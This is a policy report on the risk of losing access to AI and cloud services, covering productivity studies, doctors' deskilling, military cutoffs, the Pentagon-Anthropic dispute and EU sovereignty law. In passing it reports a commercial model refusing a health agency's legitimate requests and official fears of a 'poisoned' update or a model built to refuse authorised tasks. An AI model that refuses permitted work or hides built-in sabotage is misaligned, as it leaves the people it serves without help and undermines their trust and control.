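People who depend most on AI may not join studies that require them to work without it. METR (2026) reported in February that many more software developers were declining to take part in its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this makes its estimate of the speed-up from AI too low. For the same reason, studies of volunteers probably understate how much a cutoff would harm the people who rely on AI most.

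Wu cites contrary evidence from research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The staff kept their faster pace even when the assistant was down, apparently because they had learned from it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI had responded to the authority's objections. It remains the best natural experiment on losing an AI service, because it came suddenly and affected users in Italy but not in neighbouring countries. The evidence is early, though, because ChatGPT was only four months old and much weaker than today's models.

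Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the GitHub activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. People usually quote this result as a 50 percent fall in output, but these users' total activity did not change. Only 2.4 percent of them published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by about 1.2 percentage points. The effect was gone by the third working day. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the dip to time spent getting round the ban, because searches for tools that disguise a user's location had jumped.

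Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It used data on over 36,000 users and broader measures of output, and found no overall effect in the first four working days. Italian users, mainly the experienced ones, closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests for changes). Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their work. A possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty.

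*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. The study followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. When ChatGPT returned, the Italian developers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 percent more. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for that group.

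Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the time covered, since software takes weeks to design, write and test, and four days are too few to show a slowdown. This explains the difference in the overall effect convincingly but the contradiction about beginners less well, although a beginner might do better for two days and then get stuck on something new. The longer study is also the better guide to the effects of a cutoff, which could easily last a month. A loss of 6.4 percent over 20 working days is modest, about 1.3 days of work per developer. But Italians could still use GitHub's own coding assistant and other chatbots, and many could bypass the block. Programmers who let AI agents write most of their code today would probably lose more, though nobody has measured this during a ban.

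### Do doctors lose skills they share with a machine?

If doctors get worse at a task while AI helps them with it, a cutoff leaves them worse at it than before they had the AI. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected polyps (growths) on the screen. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, the kind of polyp that can turn into cancer.

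Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began to use it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Sánchez accepts this as an early signal but points out that the study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres.

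A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was available, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
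|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and lost that advantage without it. Their final rate of 36.3 percent was higher than at the start, but they were seeing older patients by then, and the gain disappeared after adjustment for such differences. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase. Individual results varied in both directions, and a few of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss of skill.

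The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers studied their examinations without it, so they may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study is much closer to a cutoff, and its results are fairly reassuring, but they average all the examinations after removal, so they don't show how the first few days went.

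Two other studies also suggest that using AI does not weaken doctors' skills. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may also have improved with practice over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality measures, but they compared only six doctors.

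All of these doctors knew how to examine a bowel or were learning to, and the software only highlighted spots on a screen they were already watching. Losing a tool that has taken over a whole task could be harder. One of the Korean diarists, a junior programmer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

### British hospitals and cyber defenders in June 2026

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). He did not name any hospital in that remark, and no British hospital appears to have reported disrupted treatment since.

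Carns was probably right in the narrow sense that some hospital staff had accounts and could no longer use the model. It is unlikely that any hospital depended on a three-day-old model for patient care, since a careful hospital needs weeks to test one. The exception would be a hospital whose software switched to the newest model automatically, an arrangement that Greenberg Traurig singled out as a risk. Such a hospital would have changed models twice within a week, first to Fable and then back to an older one, without testing either change.

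Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. A hospital in that position has to pay for its own replacement and testing. Hospitals that lost Fable still had other models and their staff, whereas a power failure would leave only minutes before patients on ventilators started to die. Several politicians described the stakes as higher than the evidence supports, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who called AI critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity.

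The security specialists who signed the open letter against the order had a stronger case, because these models are best at finding software flaws. Yet nobody seems to have published a count of break-ins or unrepaired flaws that resulted from the two to three weeks without the models. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger to cyber defence prospective rather than immediate, since most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, that defenders can fix without a frontier model.

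How much an interruption harms defenders also depends on what they use the model for. A team that already knows of more flaws than it can repair loses little if it can't search for new ones for eighteen days. The harm is greater for a team that relies on the model to write the repairs or to analyse an attack in progress, because the interruption delays urgent work.

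## What does revocable access mean for armed forces?

Armed forces rely on outside providers for a good part of what they fight with. They buy satellite internet, satellite images and, since about 2024, AI models from private companies, and allies share intelligence with them. An emergency department that loses a tool can send some patients elsewhere, but an army in the middle of an attack can't pass the fighting to someone else, and the enemy gains from every hour the army spends without the service.

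In three cases since 2022, a company or an ally limited a service that soldiers or intelligence officers were using. In a fourth, the Pentagon expelled a supplier because it feared what that supplier might do. Only the fourth case centred on a frontier AI model, so the others are mainly evidence of how quickly armed forces adapt.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units soon used it to talk to each other, fly drones and direct artillery. The company, and in practice its chief executive, Elon Musk, decided where it worked.

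In September 2022 Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection near the coast. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to cut the coverage. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that Starlink had never worked there and that Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. By the corrected account, Musk refused to extend a service, and a customer can at least discover such a refusal before an operation by asking.

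Reuters reported in July 2025 that, according to its sources, Musk ordered engineers at the end of September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went offline, troops lost contact with one another, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces in the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and nobody has published how long the outage lasted. Ukraine retook the area that November, so the outage, if it happened as described, delayed the recapture but did not prevent it.

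In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, which it had never meant as a weapon. Ukrainian drone units kept using it anyway. Three years later, SpaceX's control over access helped Ukraine. The company began to accept only terminals that the Ukrainian authorities had registered, and Russian units could no longer use the smuggled ones they had relied on.

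Chavez thinks that enforceable rights to leave a provider can reduce the risk from a company's discretion. Ukraine could have made little use of such rights, because no other satellite network offered comparable coverage with such small, cheap terminals.

### A week without American intelligence

On 28 February 2025 President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued on camera at the White House. The United States paused arms deliveries on 3 March, and on 5 March officials confirmed that it had also stopped sharing intelligence. Two days later the American satellite imagery company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in the programme that supplied them with Maxar's commercial images. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington immediately lifted the pause.

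American data had helped Ukraine aim long-range rockets and see missile attacks coming. During the week of the pause, Russian troops were driving the Ukrainians out of Russia's Kursk region, and they retook its main occupied town, Sudzha, around 13 March. Some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause, but Russian drones had already been cutting the supply roads for weeks, so the pause more likely hastened the retreat than caused it. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which softened the loss, though outsiders cannot judge by how much.

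The pause in US intelligence sharing with Ukraine is the clearest case of coercion by cutoff in the military record. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared it to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood: "You got their attention." Ukraine agreed to a full ceasefire, and the US restored the service the same day. Ukraine gave up fairly little, though, since Zelensky had already offered a truce in the air and at sea, and Russia then declined the full ceasefire. Ukraine had also lost its arms deliveries, so the intelligence cutoff was not the only pressure on it. The result fits the pattern Drezner described, in which friends yield to pressure more readily than enemies do.

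### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic-intelligence service, was storing recordings of very large numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued.

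The recordings had gone by the time Microsoft withdrew access. The *Guardian*'s sources said that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. That speed is plausible, since moving 8,000 terabytes over a single connection of 100 gigabits a second takes about seven and a half days, and large clouds have many such connections. An Israeli official said that Microsoft's decision did no damage to the army's operational capabilities. The official had an obvious motive to say so, but the claim may well be true, because seven weeks passed between the article and the withdrawal.

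Microsoft stopped providing a service that was being used in breach of its terms, but this did not end the surveillance. Once the data had left its servers, Microsoft no longer had any way to end it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means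 of enforcing these bans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was preparing to offer Claude on its internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the law and the government decide how the country fights, and that a vendor must not have a veto.

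On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The judge later remarked that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth added that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and he issued the formal designation on 3 March.

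### Was the fear reasonable?

The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress had foreign hardware and software in mind. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic fitted the definition because it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive's later questions to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation.

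The second episode seems to be weak evidence of dependence. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody at the company had tried to stop it. The first is more serious if Michael remembers it correctly, because an officer who has to call a company during an operation depends on its judgement.

Anthropic replied, convincingly, that once it has delivered a model to a military system, it cannot access, alter or turn off that model. The model doesn't change by itself, and an update means installing a new one, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test first. The government did not rebut this. On 17 March Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's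 "true concern", and that it feared a "poisoned" update.

That narrower fear is harder to dismiss, since whoever trains a model can build in behaviour that tests miss. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic itself, and Judge Rita Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

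The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes a better case than the memorandum did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Ukraine's experience with Starlink confirms this. The risk is a good reason to have a second supplier, but a weaker reason to bar every military contractor from buying Claude for its own office work. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said a department that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

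### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August, while noting that the Pentagon remains free to choose its vendors.

The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerns a 2018 law on procurement security. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered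 authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

One court found no serious basis for the fear, and another found it reasonable. They differed partly because they applied different statutes and partly because they did not defer to the military to the same degree. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November. Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects it to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases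 since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Getting Claude out

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. The Pentagon's memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days to remove it, a period that ended around 1 September.

The Pentagon missed the deadline to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that on 11 September officials were still moving classified work to other models and hoped to finish by October. The Korean news site iNews24, citing a BBC report of 5 October, wrote that the Pentagon had by then stopped using Claude. It attributed the delay to several systems that had Claude built in, including the Maven Smart System, a platform run by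 the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence. iNews24 put the delay at about two months, but the dates allow only about five weeks.

The replacements came from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August, a day before the original deadline. No public account describes an operation that suffered from the change, but contractors did suffer. Their trade associations told the California court about cancelled contracts and said that companies had to re-engineer products that contained Claude.

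Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it in April. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other agencies were asking for it in June. Officials who wanted Mythos for cyber defence evidently didn't regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

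### What makes a military service hard to replace

| Service | Who ended or limited it | Warning | How long | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink in southern Ukraine, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | None | Unknown | A stalled encirclement |
| US intelligence and imagery for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Almost none | About a week | Poorer targeting, and an unclear share of the losses in Kursk |
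| Azure services for Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Seven weeks, through the press | Apparently for good | None known |
| Claude in the Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon | 180 days | For good, so far | Removal took seven months |

Replacing an AI model takes longer on secure military networks. Networks for classified work are closed off from the public internet, so somebody has to install each model inside them, and the defense department has to approve both the model and its maker. Vetting Anthropic for its security clearance took 18 months. The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months because Anthropic's rivals had already begun the process. A country that had cleared only one supplier might have waited well over a year.

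Isolation from the supplier also protects the user from being cut off. Claude kept running on the Pentagon's systems throughout the department's bitter dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic could not switch it off. Starlink users lack this protection, since a terminal is useless without a connection to the satellites.

Integration with other systems matters about as much. Unit 8200 mainly had to move files, and files are the same on any cloud. Maven's users work with a model through software that Palantir and others have fitted to it, so a new model needs new instructions and new tests, as in the hospital's triage program. If the model's output helps choose targets, the testing should be stricter still. Moving off Claude within 180 days would have been a respectable pace for a hospital, but the Pentagon couldn't do it even though the whole government was pressing for it.

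Then there is timing, which decides how much a short gap costs. Suppose that an enemy command post stays in one place for *S* hours and that satellite pictures of the area arrive every *R* hours. If *S* is smaller than *R*, the chance of catching the post is

*S* / *R*.

Pictures taken every 6 hours are certain to catch a post that stays in place for 12. If a substitute delivers one only every 48 hours, the chance falls to 25 percent, and a picture that takes a day to reach the gunners shows only where the post used to be. The substitute is still good enough for counting tanks at a depot. In a cutoff, the intelligence that guides strikes therefore loses its value first. Going a week without an AI model that drafts staff reports would hardly matter, but losing one that sorts drone footage in the middle of an offensive might matter a great deal.

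### Two fears

Ukraine feared losing what an ally provided, while the Pentagon feared that a domestic supplier would refuse. Both were real forms of dependence, but the second is much milder for a government as powerful as the American one. The Pentagon could threaten to compel Anthropic, it had at least three other American companies to turn to, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move to another vendor. Ukraine could only ask SpaceX and Washington for continued access.

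Requiring "all lawful uses" in every contract, as Hegseth did in January 2026, removes only one way for a supplier to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some of its legitimate requests. The refusals came from safeguards built for the general public, not from a decision to deny the agency service, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Such a refusal at a bad moment would leave a soldier without the service, just as a closed account would, so the military has good reason to want its own versions of models and to test them for refusals.

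Allied forces that use American models face risks from both the company, which sets the terms, and the US government, which can override them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, adds that a company recently called a supply chain risk has little leverage to resist Washington's demands, even those that would hurt customers abroad.

### Allies at the Ankara summit

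NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the June order against Anthropic ended. By then, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. In one government test, it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported that only a few countries, including Britain, were at first allowed to evaluate it. European institutions had publicly asked for access.

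Few people expected the subject to appear on the official agenda. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first, but for the strongest models the United States had to move first. Some leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had reportedly discussed a channel for "trusted partners" after the June order, and EU officials later took up the idea, according to Chavez.

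RUSI objects less to the sorting of users than to its secrecy. Under the president's executive order of 2 June, the government gets a voluntary first look at models above a classified threshold. An allied defence ministry therefore can't tell which future models will fall under the arrangement, or plan around it. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, partly for European organisations. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has since announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

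No ally has reported a break-in or a failed operation that it blames on missing access. But the United States has its own military reason to share access to Mythos, because allied forces exchange plans and intelligence over connected networks. If American defenders use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their networks while an ally can't search for the same flaws in its own, an attacker could come in through the ally's network.

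## How do governments and companies protect themselves against a cutoff?

An allied government worried about losing American models can ask Washington for assurances or prepare to manage without the models. Most companies and hospitals can only prepare. Preparations range from a few weeks of programming to data centres costing billions of euros, and the more expensive ones do not always protect against more kinds of cutoff.

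| Preparation | Rough cost | Helps against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that can switch to a second American provider | Weeks of programming and testing | A closed account, or an order against one company's model | Sanctions on the customer, which bind every American provider |
| A second provider from another country | The same, and often a weaker model | American sanctions on the customer as well | Orders from that country's own government |
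| Exit terms in the contract | Lawyers' time | A provider that leaves by choice | A legal order that takes effect at once |
| An American company's cloud, run from Europe | Moving to it | Hasty suspensions | An American order that stays in force |
| A European-owned cloud | Moving to it, often over years | Orders to American cloud companies | Loss of American models, updates and chips |
| Domestic models and computing | Tens of millions of dollars upwards | Withdrawal of any foreign model | Loss of new chips |

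Whether any of these protections is worth buying depends on how likely a cutoff is and how large the loss would be, as it did for the parcel company's standby system.

### A second provider

A firm whose program uses a hosted model can put a small piece of software, called a gateway, between the program and the providers. The program sends the gateway a request for "the triage model". The gateway looks up which model that name currently refers to, converts the request to that provider's format and attaches the right key. To switch providers, the firm changes one entry in a list. The gateway has to run somewhere the cutoff won't reach, because a gateway rented from the cloud company that cuts the firm off would be lost too.

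Other parts take longer to move. If a firm has adapted a model to its own data, the adapted version stays with the old provider, so the firm should keep its own copy of the training examples. Many systems also use a model to turn each passage of text into a long list of numbers, then find relevant documents by comparing the lists. Lists from different models are not comparable, so after a switch the firm may have to process its whole archive again. The Belgian hospital spent most of its seven-week switch adapting and testing the new model. A hospital that did this work in advance, and repeated it whenever either provider changed its model, could perhaps switch in days.

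A second provider helps less if the same event could stop both. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its American provider, half of it from causes specific to that provider and half from orders that would bind every American provider. If it adds a second American provider with the same risks, the chance of losing both is about 1 percent. If the second provider also has a 2 percent risk but shares none of the causes, the chance is 0.04 percent (0.02 × 0.02).

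Buying the same model through two clouds adds almost no protection against a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June, companies that reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

One recommendation is for organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. It counts only the United States and China as producers of frontier models, so following it to the letter means pairing an American provider with a Chinese one. Many hospitals and ministries would refuse to send their data to China. France's Mistral is the obvious alternative for Europeans, although Nolan notes that its models lag behind the American ones. That may not matter for sorting mail or summarising meetings.

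A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, tells national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Corvinak, a Hungarian site, calls the danger of a cutoff "switch-off risk" and recommends that European companies use several providers and do some self-hosting.

### What a contract can do

A customer can ask for advance notice, a transition period and help with moving its data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already gives cloud customers some of these protections. They can leave on no more than two months' notice and normally have thirty days to move. The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which is central to Europe's response, builds on those rules.

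Such terms work when a provider raises its prices, retires a product or falls out with a customer, because the provider can legally keep the service running for another month. Fable's users had less than five hours between the Commerce Department's letter and the shutdown, and Anthropic could not have honoured a thirty-day clause without breaking the law. A contract might still give the customer a refund or damages, but most contracts excuse a company that stops because the law requires it to.

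Customers can reduce the damage from a cutoff by keeping current copies of their data, instructions and test cases outside the provider's cloud. Their staff also need to remember how to do the work without the tool. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, warns in its opinion on the Cloud and AI Development Act that faster adoption may gradually erode the ability of people and institutions to work without the systems they are installing.

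### American clouds run from Europe

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded to European worries by offering versions of their clouds that they call sovereign, as Chavez describes. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate management from the company's other regions, and only EU residents operate it. Amazon plans to restrict those jobs to EU citizens over time. Google offers three degrees of separation: its ordinary infrastructure with extra software controls, a cloud in the customer's region run by a local partner, and a version with no internet connection.

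Microsoft has promised European oversight of its operations, encryption with keys that customers hold, and a legal challenge to any order to suspend its European operations. It has also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces Microsoft to stop.

None of these arrangements overrides an American order, which an American company must obey even if it has promised otherwise. European staff and a European board may keep the machines running for a while, but they depend on the parent company for updates and replacement parts.

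The Swiss copy goes further than the other measures because it is meant for use after Microsoft has stopped providing its services. Using it would still be hard, because the partners would need engineers who understand the code, data centres to run it in and the customers' data. American export controls apply to American technology abroad, so partners who used the code to serve a banned customer might be breaching them too. Source code is also not enough to run a frontier model, which needs its weights as well.

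Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it. That would have been useful to Nayara Energy, whose service was apparently suspended as a precaution. A provider that has publicly promised to fight cutoff orders has more reason to check what the law requires before it suspends a service. The European Commission, however, states in the introduction to its draft law that these tailored versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues", including the possible disruption of the service.

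### The European package of 3 June 2026

The Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the order against Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package includes a revised chip law and an open-source software strategy, but its Cloud and AI Development Act deals most directly with cutoffs. The act would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four levels of assurance. The table is based on the summary in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech.

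| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | All staff and equipment in the EU, a security certificate and a full list of software components. Foreign-controlled providers must also be able to keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | European ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the provider's home country |
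| 4 | European ownership and control without exceptions, and effective control of all the software |

Nearly every cloud provider that serves a public body would have to meet level 1. National governments would assess which public services need a higher level, in sectors such as energy, health care, transport, water and defence. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the model as partly French and mentions France's existing SecNumCloud scheme.

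The exception at level 3 is hard for an American company to use. The Commission can approve a country only if, among other things, that country cannot force cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services, and American sanctions law allows the government to do this. Level 2 also looks difficult, since no American company can promise that sanctions will not apply to it.

These stricter levels would cover few contracts. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. Nolan reports that about 10 percent of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European standard, and the other 90 percent would stay open to all suppliers. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1 percent.

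The draft also has a gap on AI. It counts remote access to a hosted AI system as a cloud service but excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model. So a European-owned cloud could apparently qualify for a high level while offering customers an American model. If the US government then withdrew the model, as it did in June, the hospital would lose its triage suggestions even though its cloud still complied.

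### Money and progress

The Commission estimates that the whole package needs 422 billion euros of investment over a decade, in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software. It has not settled who will pay and has said it will consult member states and the European Investment Bank. Spread evenly, this is about 42 billion euros a year. The Commission's own open-source strategy says the EU spends 264 billion euros a year on American proprietary IT, more than six times as much.

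The Cloud and AI Development Act itself provides very little money. Its provisional financial statement lists about 35 million euros from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, mostly for staff. Research programmes, member states and private investors would have to supply the rest.

The draft Cloud and AI Development Act is far from becoming law. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records that the Commission's internal quality reviewers doubted the evidence for the draft and gave a negative second opinion. They let it proceed in May 2026 but asked for further improvements. In November, members of the European Parliament called for a law that gives Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research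 Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed the draft as legislation in progress on 18 November. Once the law is in force, governments would have a year to assess their risks, so it is unlikely to change many purchases before 2028.

### Too weak or too protectionist?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said that the Commission had watered it down under pressure from Washington. Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future reach a similar conclusion in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion 2026), a close reading of the draft. They argue that the draft treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. They expect it to change little, because it reserves the stricter rules for activities that help preserve "public order".

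American industry makes the opposite complaint. On the day of the proposal, CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) called it discriminatory and warned that it could severely fragment the market. CCIA represents large technology companies that would lose sales, and the Parliament's researchers note that the critics who call the draft discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. Chavez objects instead that European ownership does not end the reliance on American chips and updates, so Europe could spend years and billions of euros and remain exposed to a cutoff.

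One provision favours European suppliers fairly openly. Public buyers would have to give points for "Union added value", such as European research or components, up to a suggested 15 out of 120. A European bidder with all 15 would beat a foreign bidder with none unless it trailed by 15 or more on the other 105 points. In practice the gap in these points would be smaller, since American companies also do research in Europe, but the points could still decide a close contest.

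For protection against cutoffs, the weakness is the more serious fault, because the strict levels cover only about a tenth of contracts and leave out the models. The complaint about protectionism also looks exaggerated, since nine contracts in ten would stay open to American suppliers. Chavez's point about chips and updates is a good reason not to expect a European cloud to be completely independent. It is a weaker argument against having one, because a cloud that keeps running for two years on its existing machines gives its customers far more time than Fable's users had.

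### Did the cutoffs change what anyone bought?

Most of the best-known European measures started before May 2025, when the prosecutor's email made headlines, so they were not a response to that case. If cutoffs drive customers away, purchases should have shifted after that month and again after June 2026.

| Measure | First announced or proposed | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | October 2023 | Open since January 2026 |
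| The German state of Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft's office software | April 2024 | Moved more than 40,000 mailboxes by October 2025 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | September 2024, in Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness | Still a proposal |
| Microsoft's code copy in Switzerland | April 2025 | A company commitment |
| The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft Office | October 2025 | A replacement chosen, with wider plans since |
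| British companies' sovereign model | After June 2026 | A plan |

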